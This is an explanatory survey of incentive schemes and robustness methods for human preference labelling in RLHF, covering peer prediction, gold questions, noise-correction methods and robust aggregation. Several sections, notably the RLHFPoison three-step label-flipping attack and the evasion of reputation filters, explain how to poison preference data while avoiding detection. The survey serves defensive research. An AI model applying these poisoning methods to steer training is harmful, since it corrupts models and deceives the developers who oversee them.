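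Suppose effort costs a rater 3 cents per comparison and raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. The right payment can lower the flip rate from 50% to 20%, but the remaining errors are honest mistakes. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* traces unreliable feedback to knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases, which higher pay would mostly not fix.

### Gold questions

A gold question is a test question whose correct answer the developer already knows. The developer mixes gold questions in with ordinary ones and pays raters a bonus for each gold question they answer correctly. Raters who cannot tell which questions are gold have to answer all of them carefully.

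The bonus must be larger if gold questions are rarer. Suppose 10% of items are gold and effort raises the chance of answering each one correctly by 30 percentage points. Effort then adds 3% of the bonus to the rater's expected income per item, so the bonus must exceed $1 to cover the 3 cents of effort. If only 1% are gold, it must exceed $10. The developer still pays a careful rater an average of about 8 cents per item, but the rater's income depends much more on luck. At the 1% rate, a careful rater who labels 100 items sees one gold question and has a one-in-five chance of missing the whole $10.

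More gold questions would reduce the role of luck, but someone has to establish the correct answers, and raters produce no new labels while answering them. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider random checks very wasteful at the scale needed, because developers hire crowds when there is too much work to check.

A test at the start is cheaper but weaker. In courses where students grade each other, students may do their best on the screening assignments to earn the right to grade, then put in less effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh credit David Evans, then at the online education company Udacity, with pointing out this problem.

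Screening can also give people a reason to lie. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites studies in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, claimed experience or devices they did not have to get better-paid work. One of these studies, Chandler and Paolacci (2017), reported that most screening answers were honest but most of the people admitted were impostors. These can both be true if few people qualify. For example, if 2% of workers own the required device and 5% of the others falsely claim to, about 70% of those admitted will be impostors.

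Preference data is also hard to check because many comparisons have no correct answer. A developer can write gold questions about clear factual errors, but a gold question about tone would penalise raters for having different tastes. If every gold question is recognisably factual, raters can answer the factual questions carefully and put less effort into the rest.

### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction schemes score a rater's report against other raters' reports, so they don't need known answers. The simplest version awards two raters one point when they give the same label to the same item.

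Suppose the two raters label answers as acceptable or unacceptable, half the answers are truly acceptable, and each rater is right 80% of the time. If both are honest, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither rater gains by changing strategy alone, because a rater who always says "acceptable" agrees with an honest one only half the time. But if both always say "acceptable" without reading anything, they agree every time and earn a full point per item, compared with an average of 0.68 when both are honest.

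When raters are paid for agreeing with each other, honesty is not an equilibrium if one label is much more common. Suppose 95% of the answers are acceptable, and an honest rater, who sometimes makes mistakes, reports "acceptable" 77% of the time. Someone who always reports "acceptable" will match that rater on 77% of items, while another honest rater will match on only 68%. Even a rater who has read an answer carefully and found it unacceptable should expect an honest colleague to agree only about 30% of the time. That rater is therefore likely to earn more by reporting "acceptable", and the developer loses the rare reports of unacceptable answers that it hired raters to provide.

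### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh solve this by paying only for agreement beyond what the raters' general habits would produce. For each item a rater labels, the scheme works as follows:

1. Choose another rater who labelled the same item. Score 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't.
2. Take some other items that only the first rater labelled, and the same number that only the second rater labelled. Calculate the share that each rater called acceptable, and call these shares a and b.
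3. Subtract ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which is how often the two would agree if each tossed a coin weighted to match their own habits.
4. Multiply the result by a fixed sum of money per point.

If the items are balanced and two honest raters are each right 80% of the time, a and b are both one half on average, and the expected score is 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. If both raters always say "acceptable", they agree on every item, but a and b are both 1, so the scheme subtracts 1 and they earn nothing. Random answers also earn nothing on average, whatever the mix of labels.

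| The rater | The other rater | Points for simple agreement | Points after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| is honest | is honest | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| always gives the same answer | is honest | 0.50 | 0 |
| always gives the same answer | gives that answer too | 1 | 0 |
| reverses every label | is honest | 0.32 | −0.18 |
| reverses every label | reverses every label | 0.68 | 0.18 |

The subtraction also makes rare warnings worth reporting. When 95% of answers are acceptable, an honest colleague calls 23% of all answers unacceptable, but about 30% of those the first rater found unacceptable. The first rater therefore earns about 0.07 points on average for reporting a problem and loses the same amount for hiding it. But the average score for honest work falls from 0.18 to about 0.03, so the developer has to pay roughly five times as much per point to make the effort worthwhile.

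Pay also depends on the other raters' accuracy. On balanced items, the expected score is

2 × (own accuracy − 0.5) × (other rater's accuracy − 0.5)

A rater who is right 80% of the time earns 0.18 points when matched with someone equally good, but only 0.06 when matched with someone who is right 60% of the time. At 20 cents a point, the first match pays 3.6 cents, enough to cover 3 cents of effort, while the second pays only 1.2 cents. A careful rater surrounded by careless ones would therefore be paid less than the effort of careful work is worth to them.

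If every rater guesses, none can gain by working, because a careful label matches a random one only by chance. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest work pays every rater at least as much as any other equilibrium, provided raters have no reason to treat some tasks differently from others. They also prove that the guessing equilibrium disappears if raters have any chance, however small, of being paired with a trusted rater who always works honestly. The developer doesn't need to know who the trusted raters are.

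That result depends on a high enough payment per point. If one match in ten is with a trusted rater who is right 80% of the time, a rater who starts working while the others guess can expect only 0.018 points per item. The developer would then have to pay about $1.67 per point to cover 3 cents of effort. At that rate, each label would cost the developer about 30 cents once everyone had switched to honest work.

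Trusted raters also help with the last row of the table, where all the raters reverse every label. Those raters agree as often as honest raters do, so they earn the same pay. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this strategy unnatural and risky for the raters, and matching some of them with honest, trusted raters would make it less profitable. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows that, in certain settings, no truthful scheme that lacks prior knowledge about the answers can pay more for honesty than for a relabelling that everyone adopts. Dawid and Skene's error model has the same symmetry between honest labels and a shared relabelling.

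### What misreporting costs

The table shows what a strategic rater gives up by lying. If the other raters are honest, reversing a label changes its expected score from 0.18 to −0.18, a loss of 0.36 points, or 7.2 cents at 20 cents a point. A rater who reverses 1,000 labels gives up $72, and one who reverses only the 50 that matter most to them gives up $3.60. Anyone who values the changed result more than the lost pay will still misreport.

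Raising the payment per point raises this cost but also the wage bill, since the loss from reversing a label is always twice what an honest label earns. If changing the model's behaviour is worth $10,000 to a company and takes 1,000 false labels, the developer would have to pay more than $5 per honest label to deter the company. Getting a payment-seeking rater to work takes 3.6 cents per label.

Scores can be negative, and few raters would accept a job in which they might owe money. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score. At 20 cents a point, an honest rater then earns 23.6 cents per label, a guesser earns 20 cents, and a rater who reverses every label earns 16.4 cents. Adding the point doesn't change the differences in cents, but the rater who reverses every label now earns 69% of an honest rater's pay.

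An attacker with outside funding can ignore these losses. Even an attacker who needs the money may lose little, because a backdoor requires false labels only on the poisoned comparisons. Someone who labels honestly 97% of the time and reverses the other 3% gives up about 6% of the expected score. Attackers matched with each other on the poisoned comparisons may lose even less, since they can agree on the false label. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume raters don't know whom the scheme will compare them with.

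### Honest raters with unusual tastes

The subtraction protects a rater who notices an uncommon fault, because careful colleagues are more likely than usual to notice it too. It does not protect a rater whose tastes differ from most people's. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that each item has a true quality, which every diligent rater identifies more often than not.

Suppose each comparison is between a concise answer and a detailed one, shown in random order. Of the raters, 70% always prefer the concise answer and 30% always prefer the detailed one. An honest rater in the majority agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 70% of the time and earns 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 points per comparison. An honest rater in the minority agrees 30% of the time and loses 0.2, so she can gain 0.4 points per comparison by pretending to prefer concise answers. If every minority rater does this, the developer sees unanimous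 support for concise answers and trains the model to produce them.

This honest rater gets the same low score as someone from the majority who reverses every label, because their reports are the same. According to Kong and Schoenebeck, the two main challenges for such schemes are to get honest reports from people who think they are in a minority and to reward effort without rewarding collusion.

Their approach pays each rater for the mutual information between their reports and a colleague's, which measures how much one set of reports helps to predict the other. Guessing or ignoring what one has seen can only reduce this information, so no such strategy pays better than honesty. With many similar questions, this holds whatever the other raters do. In the example above, 30% agreement is as informative as 70%, so raters in both groups would earn about 0.12 bits per comparison. The scheme therefore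 stops penalising the minority, but for the same reason it doesn't penalise a rater who reverses every label.

Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks raters for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It gives higher scores to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, so it can reward a minority view if the crowd underestimates how many people hold it. Dasgupta and Ghosh object that the original version needs an ever-growing number of raters per item to guarantee honesty. Preference datasets often have only one rater per item.

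### Schemes for comparisons and rankings

Pairwise comparisons don't fit the Dasgupta and Ghosh scheme neatly, because its subtraction relies on unrelated tasks and comparisons that share an output are related. If A beats B and B beats C, then A probably beats C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this relationship to build a payment rule that covers the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose a rater compares outputs A and B. The scheme uses a third output, C, and two other raters, one who compared A with C and one who compared C with B. If the first rater prefers A to B, they gain 2 points when the other two raters prefer A to C and C to B. They lose 2 points when both of the others have the opposite preferences, and get nothing when only one does.

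Suppose the rewards of A, C and B are 1, 0.5 and 0. Raters prefer A to C 62% of the time, and C to B just as often. Reporting A earns 0.49 points on average, and reporting B loses 0.49. If C's reward is 4 instead, the other two raters will nearly always choose C, and the expected gain from reporting A shrinks to 0.06. Each rater needs to judge only one pair, but the developer may have to collect up to six times as many comparisons to complete the triangles.

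In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask raters to rank several outputs and go back to paying for simple agreement. A rater gains a point for each pair of outputs they order the same way as another rater and loses a point for each pair they order differently. If one ranks three outputs A, B, C and the other ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each scores 1.

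Simple agreement failed in the earlier example because one label was more common than the other. In a ranking, raters have no reason to expect the first output to be better than the second before they read them. A rater who then judges the first better should expect a colleague to agree more often than not. The proof assumes that no output is favored in advance and that every rater's impressions match one true order more often than they contradict it. This allows raters to differ in accuracy but not in taste, so a rater with unusual preferences still has a reason to hide them.

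When these conditions hold and the other raters are honest, an honest ranking is at least as likely as any other to reach any given score. This is stronger than a guarantee of the highest average pay, and it matters if, for example, the developer rehires only raters who score above some minimum. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) found no earlier scheme that had this property naturally without strong assumptions. The simple fix is to turn each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, but that often makes pay less sensitive to the quality of the work.

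Raters could still all submit the same ranking without reading the outputs. To prevent this, *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* recommends shuffling and rephrasing them for each rater, so that "rank them in the order shown" no longer produces agreement. This doesn't stop raters from agreeing on a feature they can see at a glance, which the paper calls a cheap signal. Its example is ranking peer reviews by the authors' institutions.

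Length could serve the same purpose for chatbot answers. If all raters pick the longer of two answers, they always agree, and random ordering keeps their labels balanced. The Dasgupta and Ghosh scheme would pay them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points per comparison, almost three times what they would earn by rating honestly. The danger is that many raters start doing this, since a single rater who did it among honest ones would earn only 0.06 points if the longer answer is better 60% of the time.

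The tests of these two schemes used simulated raters and existing data, and both papers used a collection of people's sushi preferences. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* found that average pay fell as one person's ranking was scrambled more. Honest rankings generally did better than random ones, but not at every level of pay. These results show that the payments track the quality of a report, but not whether real raters would work harder for them.

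Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, built on the same assumptions as reward modelling. They want it to have three properties:

- Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, which concerns equilibria in which raters submit labels that carry no information.
- ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility, a version of the requirement that honesty should be an equilibrium.
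- Effort Competitiveness, which concerns whether the scheme rewards effort.

They write that they "hope to prove" all three, so for now the properties are design goals.

### Influence as a reward for accuracy

Money is not the only possible reward. In their 2024 paper, Hao and Duan argue that payments involve complicated billing, and they reward accurate raters with more influence over the model instead. Each rater reports a probability that users will prefer output A. The developer trains the model on a weighted average of these reports, releases it, and later observes what users actually preferred. It then multiplies each rater's weight by

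1 − α × (average squared error of the rater's reports)

where α sets how quickly weights change.

Under squared error, a rater who wants as much weight as possible does best to report their true belief, because that report has the lowest expected error. If a rater believes the probability is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an expected squared error of 0.24, reporting 0.8 gives 0.28, and reporting 1 gives 0.4.

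Other sensible-looking formulas fail this test. In the 2026 paper, Hao and Duan consider a rule that gives a weight of 1 for an error of at most 0.2, 0.5 for a larger error of at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes 0.6 and reports it can expect a weight of 0.3, but reporting 0.8 raises the expected weight to 0.6.

They also prove that the average squared error of the combined reports approaches that of the best single rater. For five raters, the proof limits the gap to about 0.12 after 500 rounds. This is a loose bound, since always reporting 0.5 gives a squared error of only 0.25. With weekly updates, 500 rounds would also take almost ten years. In a 500-round simulation, the most accurate of five raters ended up with over 90% of the weight, but the other four were off by at least 0.45 on every report, which made the best rater unusually easy to find.

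The scheme needs evidence from outside the crowd. Hao and Duan prove that if the developer instead based the weights on accuracy estimated with Dawid and Skene's method, raters could gain weight by siding with the majority. In the 2026 paper, the evidence comes from sources such as road sensors that later show whether a route was congested. It does not have to be perfect. If it is wrong at most 5% of the time, a rater's best report is within 0.05 of their true belief, and the limit on the average gap rises by 0.1. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such source. They tested the scheme by training the small language model GPT-2 to tell whether a radio channel was busy. The scheme beat the alternatives, including the median, but the reports came from radio measurements, not people's opinions.

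For a chatbot, the later evidence would be which answers users prefer. Raters would then gain influence by predicting what the typical user prefers, so a rater with unusual tastes would have to set those tastes aside to keep their influence.

The proof also doesn't cover raters who want weight in order to change the model. Such a rater could report accurately for many rounds, then use the accumulated weight to push for a preferred result. In the last round, the rater has no future weight to lose by misreporting. The median's protection also depends on raters' goals. Hao and Duan's 2024 paper finds that raters who want their own report to be chosen will abandon their real views and converge on a common number.

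### Ratings written by AI

A payment-seeking rater can also save effort by asking a chatbot to choose. Gold questions may not detect this, because in Gao and colleagues' figures, AI judges matched the reference answers about as often as crowd workers did. A rater who pasted every comparison into such a model would do roughly as well on gold questions as one who read the answers.

Peer prediction could make matters worse, because a chatbot's opinion is another signal that takes little effort to get. Suppose the chatbot is right 80% of the time, the same as a careful person, and its mistakes are unrelated to people's. Under the Dasgupta and Ghosh scheme, a rater who uses it earns an average of 0.18 points per comparison when matched with an honest rater. Two raters who use the same chatbot always agree, so they earn an average of 0.5 each. If 30% of raters use it, they average about 0.28 points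 without doing the work, while honest raters still earn 0.18. The difference grows as more raters switch to the chatbot.

Raters who copy the chatbot's answers would also repeat its mistakes, and ten copies of an answer contain no more information than one. Paying more for accuracy or agreement can't correct this, because it rewards the chatbot's answers in the same way as a person's. To know whose judgement it is paying for, the developer would have to check how raters produce their labels.

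## When deliberate misreports are treated as random error

A developer who cannot tell why labels are wrong may treat all the errors as noise, assume labels are flipped at some rate and correct for it. This works for random errors, which average out as the dataset grows. Deliberate misreports tend to err in the same direction, so collecting more labels makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

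### A correction that makes the estimate worse

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer output A to output B, but 15 of those 60 report B, perhaps to push the reward model towards a style they like in other answers. Everyone else is honest, so 45% report A. With 100 labels, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the developer could still believe that most raters prefer A. If 10,000 raters behave in the same proportions, the margin shrinks to about 1 point, and the developer will be almost sure, wrongly, that most prefer B.

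If the developer assumes a flip rate of 0.2, the correction gives (0.45 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 42%. The raw figure was 15 points from the truth, and the corrected one is 18 points away. The reason is easier to see when the formula measures distances from one half:

corrected share − 1/2 = (reported share − 1/2) / (1 − 2q)

At q = 0.2, the correction multiplies the reported share's distance from 50% by 1.67, whatever caused that distance. Random flips pull a majority towards 50%, and the correction reverses this. Here the misreports have moved the reported share to the wrong side of 50%, so the correction moves it further from the true share. A higher q makes the error larger, and q = 0.4 turns the reported 45% into 25%. No q below 0.5 can bring the estimate back above 50%.

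The correction still removes the random errors, but not the deliberate misreports. If all the raters also flip their labels at random 20% of the time, 47% report A, and the formula returns 45%, the share that would report A without the random flips.

A different formula would recover the 60%. A quarter of the raters who prefer A report B, and nobody misreports in the other direction, so the developer could divide 45% by 0.75. But the developer would first need to know the direction and rate of misreporting for this comparison, and both depend on what the misreporters want.

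### The same number of flips, chosen differently

An early experiment on language models measured how much the choice of labels matters. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, used about 330,000 comparisons that raters had labelled for harmlessness, and trained a model with 7 billion parameters. The attacker wanted longer answers, which cost more when a provider charges by length, and could only flip labels. The attack selected them in three steps:

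1. Find the comparisons in which the preferred answer is shorter, so that a flip rewards the longer one.
2. Keep those to which a reward model trained on clean data gives nearly equal rewards, up to a quarter of the dataset. Flipping them does little damage to safety training.
3. Flip the comparisons with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

For comparison, the researchers also flipped 5% at random from the group found in step 1.

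| | No flips | Random flips | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens (word pieces) | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57% | 73% |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

The chosen flips lengthened answers by about 23 tokens, more than twice as much as the same number of random flips. The difference would probably have been larger with truly random errors, because every "random" flip in this test also favoured a longer answer. However, the random flips did more damage to safety. The attacker had deliberately avoided such damage because a large drop in safety would have made the attack easier to notice. Without step 2, the average answer grew to 116 tokens, but 16.7% of answers were harmful.

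The attack had limits. When the attacker could flip only 1% of the labels, choosing them carefully had no clear advantage over choosing them at random. The attacker also had access to the whole dataset, which a single hired rater would not. But the attacker did not need the clean reward model, because a publicly available model for detecting harmful content worked about as well in step 2, and the average answer reached 91 tokens.

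These results need not conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same error rate. One kind fell mostly on pairs of similar quality, much like the flips that survive step 2. But no opponent chose any of the errors in their study, and a flip was as likely to favour a long answer as a short one. In *RLHFPoison*, every flip favoured the longer answer, so the reward model could learn a consistent pattern from the flips.

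The number of false labels is a poor guide to how much they can change a model. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an attack method that takes an already poisoned dataset and looks for another that produces the same reward function with fewer flipped labels.

### Noise-robust training against chosen flips

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues also tested methods that other researchers had built for noise or for changing populations. They flipped 30% of the labels, either at random or in the highest-impact comparisons. They gave the true flip rate to rDPO, which uses the flip-rate correction. The table shows how far each model was from one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels, where zero means no difference.

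| Method | No flips | Random flips | Highest-impact flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 |
| DR-DPO | near 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 |

rDPO removed about three quarters of the divergence when labels were flipped at random, but nearly doubled it when the same number of flips were chosen deliberately. The 30% flip rate that rDPO assumed was correct on average but wrong for every individual comparison, because the labels in the high-impact group were all false and the rest were all true.

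This matters because rDPO changes how strongly each label pulls on the model. In ordinary DPO, a label that the model already fits well has a pull close to zero. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that rDPO adds a constant q / (1 − 2q) to the strength of each label's pull, which is 0.75 at a flip rate of 30%. When flips are random, the extra pulls from true labels outweigh those from false ones by the right amount on average. In the chosen attack, the comparisons with the most influence on the model all carry false labels, and the correction strengthens their pull.

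DR-DPO gives less weight to labels that the model fits poorly, which should help if false labels fit worse than true ones. But once a model has started to learn a consistent set of false labels, the honest labels that contradict them also fit poorly and lose weight. The flips added little to the divergence of WDPO and KLDPO, which makes them look robust in the last column, but both had diverged almost as far on clean data.

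Yang and colleagues tested a targeted attack that selects flips by the direction each one pushes training, rather than the size of its effect. The target was the mirror image of the clean model, on the opposite side of the starting model. Under ordinary DPO, the attacked model's parameters ended up 30.7 from the clean model's, compared with 25.2 for the highest-impact flips. The target was 40.3 from the clean model.

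Xu and colleagues propose estimating a separate flip rate for every comparison instead of relying on an average that can mislead. Their method predicts the rate from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable the text is, and the gap between the model's rewards. In principle, it could learn that labels are unreliable when one answer is much longer, as in *RLHFPoison*. However, the prediction is the same whichever answer the rater picked, so the method treats honest and false labels on similar pairs alike. The proof that the estimated rates converge also assumes that the model already predicts the true preferences, which is doubtful when it was trained on directed misreports.

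### How training enlarges a small bias

The reward model is only an intermediate step, and the policy trained on it can turn a small error into a large change in behaviour. In standard RLHF, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of producing A instead of B by

exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A small β makes the policy more sensitive to differences in reward. Suppose β is 0.1, A and B are the only possible answers, and the starting model is equally likely to produce either.

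| What the 100 raters do | Share the developer uses for A | Fitted reward gap | Policy produces A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are honest | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| All flip labels at random, q = 0.2 | 56% | 0.24 | 92% |
| 15 deliberately report B | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 15 deliberately report B, and the developer corrects for q = 0.2 | 42% | −0.34 | 3% |

The policy still nearly always produces A when random errors make an average of 20 labels wrong, but it nearly always produces B when raters deliberately misreport only 15. The correction changes the estimate by only 3 points but removes three quarters of the remaining A answers.

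Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured this effect with a bias that the raters shared. They added a signature to every answer, with a first name that suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 raters who tended to favour certain names. If two answers were equally good, a rater with the average bias would pick the one with the favoured signature about 73% of the time. The language model at first used the favoured and unfavoured signatures equally often, but after ordinary DPO it used the favoured one with probability 0.96.

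These raters were prejudiced and weren't trying to steer the model, but the training method receives the same kind of label from raters who are. Ferrara and colleagues add a term for each rater's bias to the Bradley–Terry formula, which removed 81 to 95% of the shift. The developer has to name the biased feature in advance, which is harder when raters hide what they are trying to promote. The labels also show only how raters differ. If every rater favours a feature, the developer can't tell from the labels whether the feature improves answers or the raters share a bias. The developer must then decide how often the feature should appear in the model's answers.

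The *RLHFPoison* results show a similar jump between the reward model and the final policy. The clean reward model preferred the longer answer in 41.5% of test comparisons. Flipping selected preference labels raised this to 50.2%, which looks like no length preference, but the final model's answers were 36% longer on average. Wang and colleagues also found that more reinforcement learning made the model more vulnerable to the attack.

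Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) explain in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that training a policy amplifies the preference model's errors instead of averaging over them, because training favours whatever the model overvalues. They discuss errors in areas where the developer has little data. Collecting additional honest comparisons there would shrink those errors, but if the same share of raters misreports in every batch, the new data will also contain a directed error.

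### Earning trust and spending it

Estimating each rater's accuracy, rather than using one flip rate for everyone, should expose a rater who lies often, but it can miss one who labels honestly most of the time and lies only when it matters. Suppose an attacker labels 95 of 100 items correctly and lies about the other five. On those five, two honest raters who are each right 80% of the time disagree with the attacker. For each possible answer, Dawid and Skene's method multiplies the probabilities of the three labels. If the two answers are equally common, the attacker's answer gets 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.038 and the honest answer gets 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032, so the method gives the false answer a 54% chance of being right.

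If two such attackers lie together against three honest raters, the method raises the false answer's probability to 85%. In the next round of estimation, it counts the lies as mostly correct and raises the attackers' accuracy scores.

The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that a rater with 95% accuracy has a 5% chance of error on every item, and that raters make mistakes independently. Kleindessner and Awasthi, in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, drop both assumptions for almost half the crowd, allowing those workers to have a different error rate on each task and to collude perfectly. A single trust weight per rater, as in TriTrust-PBRL, has the same weakness as a single accuracy figure, since it represents someone who lies about 5% of items as slightly careless on all of them.

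A worker's good record can also be out of date. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) lists behaviours that standard models miss, including answering the first few tasks accurately and the rest at random. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) makes the related point that a reputation score reflects only a worker's skill on earlier tasks.

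Jagabathula and colleagues therefore separate reliability, or how often a worker is right, from reputation, or how closely the worker's pattern of labels resembles that of honest workers. Their earlier paper, *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing*, notes that adversarial workers need not always give wrong answers. Their simpler reputation score uses only tasks on which workers disagree. On each of these tasks, a worker's penalty is 1 divided by the number of workers who gave the same label, so workers in a small minority get large penalties. The final score is the worker's average penalty.

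Attackers can evade a filter based on this score even when they are a small part of the crowd. Suppose 1,000 honest workers never make a mistake, and five of them label each of 6,000 tasks. Six attackers label every task and always give the wrong answer, so they make up 0.6% of the workers but provide 55% of the labels on each task. Each honest worker has an average penalty of 1/5 and each attacker 1/6, so a filter that removes the workers with the highest penalties removes honest ones. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that majority voting gets every task wrong in this situation, and so does the EM method if it starts from the majority vote.

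Their second score handles this attack better. For each disputed task, it selects one worker from each side to take a full penalty, spreads these penalties as evenly as possible, and adds them up instead of averaging. The six attackers share 6,000 penalties, or 1,000 each, while the honest workers get about six each. A developer who assigns the tasks can also prevent the attack by limiting how many each person labels.

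Neither remedy stops an attacker who does a normal amount of work. If one honest worker labels a set of tasks and one attacker gives the opposite answer to each, no one can tell from the labels which worker is honest.

### When noise methods still help

Noise methods depend on the pattern of errors, not the motive, so they can help with deliberate misreports that look like noise. If 15 raters who prefer A report B while 15 who prefer B report A, the reported share is still 60%. More generally, raters who misreport for unrelated reasons produce errors that partly cancel. The best evidence is Yang and colleagues' test, where rDPO cut the divergence from 0.041 to 0.010 even though random flips had made 30% of the labels false. The result would be the same whether someone flipped those labels through carelessness or malice.

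The methods can also help when there are few misreporters. Suppose all 100 raters in the first example flip 20% of their labels at random, and five who prefer A also deliberately report B. The developer sees 53% for A, and the correction raises this to 55%, closer to the true 60%. The correction improves the estimate as long as fewer than ten raters misreport. At ten, the two outputs appear tied, and beyond that the correction moves the estimate further from 60%.

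Jagabathula and colleagues tested the removal of a few suspicious workers on five real crowdsourcing datasets, with six methods of combining labels, including majority voting and EM. Removing up to ten workers with unusual labeling patterns improved accuracy by 9.8% on average. Nobody knew which of these workers had bad intentions, so the gain may have come largely from careless workers with odd habits, such as giving the same answer every time. Where a task had no objective answer, the researchers treated the majority opinion as correct, and in those cases this kind of filter could remove people who sincerely disagree.

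*The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems* (2014) found that using even very inaccurate estimates of workers' reputations to assign tasks can greatly improve results. More advanced methods, which infer the answers to many tasks together, improved results further in ordinary conditions but could perform extremely badly against adversaries.

Filtering individual labels gave a more mixed result in *RLHFPoison*. The researchers removed the 5% of comparisons that the model fitted worst and retrained it. The average answer length fell from 86 tokens to 77, about 40% of the way back to the clean model's length, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. The filter had probably removed some honest labels on difficult safety questions.

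Raters who reverse every answer are easier to handle, because their labels still carry information. TriTrust-PBRL used this information by giving such raters negative trust weights, in simulations where most raters were reliable. Xu and colleagues' method can do something similar for individual comparisons, moving the model towards the answer the rater rejected when the estimated flip rate is above one half. But someone who wants to influence a model has little reason to reverse every answer. A strategic rater agrees with the other raters on many comparisons and gains nothing by lying about those, and an attacker who lies only occasionally keeps a good accuracy score.

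## When attack is assumed and the raters are strategic, careless or in the minority

A developer who cannot tell why labels are wrong may prepare for an attack, because a guarantee against the worst possible reports also covers careless and strategic ones. But the guarantee only limits how far bad reports can move the result, so raters may still gain by lying. The defence also has drawbacks even if nobody attacks. It may do the most harm to honest raters with unusual views, because a defence that looks for outliers will flag their labels too.

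### Why a robust rule can reward lying

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, can withstand any minority of attackers. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where every rater wants to pull the median towards a personal target. The paper measures the gain from lying as the distance between the result and the rater's target after an honest report, divided by the same distance after a lie. If no lie brings the gain above 1, the rater has no reason to misreport.

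Under the geometric median, each rater pulls the result towards their report with one unit of force, however far away the report is, and the result settles where the forces cancel. Under the mean, the pull grows with distance, so a single extreme report can move the result anywhere. The geometric median prevents this, but a rater can still choose the direction of their pull.

Suppose three raters report how much warmth and detail they want in a chatbot's answers. Rater 1 wants 0 of each, and rater 2 wants a warmth of 0 and a detail of 2. Rater 3 wants so much warmth that their pull always points almost directly towards more warmth. Three equal pulls cancel only when they point 120 degrees apart.

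| Rater 2's report (warmth, detail) | Result (warmth, detail) | Distance from what rater 2 wants |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), honest | (0.58, 1.00) | 1.15 |
| (0, 3), exaggerated | (0.87, 1.50) | 1.00 |

Exaggerating gives rater 2 a gain of 1.15, the figure that El-Mhamdi and colleagues derive for this kind of arrangement. It works because the other two pulls confine the result to a sloping line, on which more detail always comes with more warmth. Rater 2 would do better with more detail than an honest report produces, even with the extra warmth, but can get it only by asking for more detail than they want.

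El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no number limits the gain from lying in every situation, so the geometric median is not even approximately strategyproof. A gain of 1.15 may be too small to justify working out the lie, but the gain can be far larger. The worst cases arise when the other raters disagree strongly about one feature and hardly at all about the rest. On the polarised feature, most raters are far from the result on one side or the other, so their pulls barely change when it moves a little. On a feature they agree about, even a small move makes many of them pull back against it. One rater's unit of force therefore moves the result much further on the polarised feature.

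Suppose the same pull moves the result four times as far on the polarised feature as on another feature, and a rater's distant target is equally far away on both. An honest report pulls with a force of 0.71 on each. A report closer to the polarised feature's axis pulls with 0.97 on that feature and 0.24 on the other, and moves the result about 17% further towards the rater's real target.

If many raters do this, their reports look more polarised than their real views, which gives everyone a stronger reason to exaggerate. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that this cycle could lead raters to ignore every feature except the most polarised one. A developer might then learn mostly which side of a political argument raters are on, and little about what they find clear or useful.

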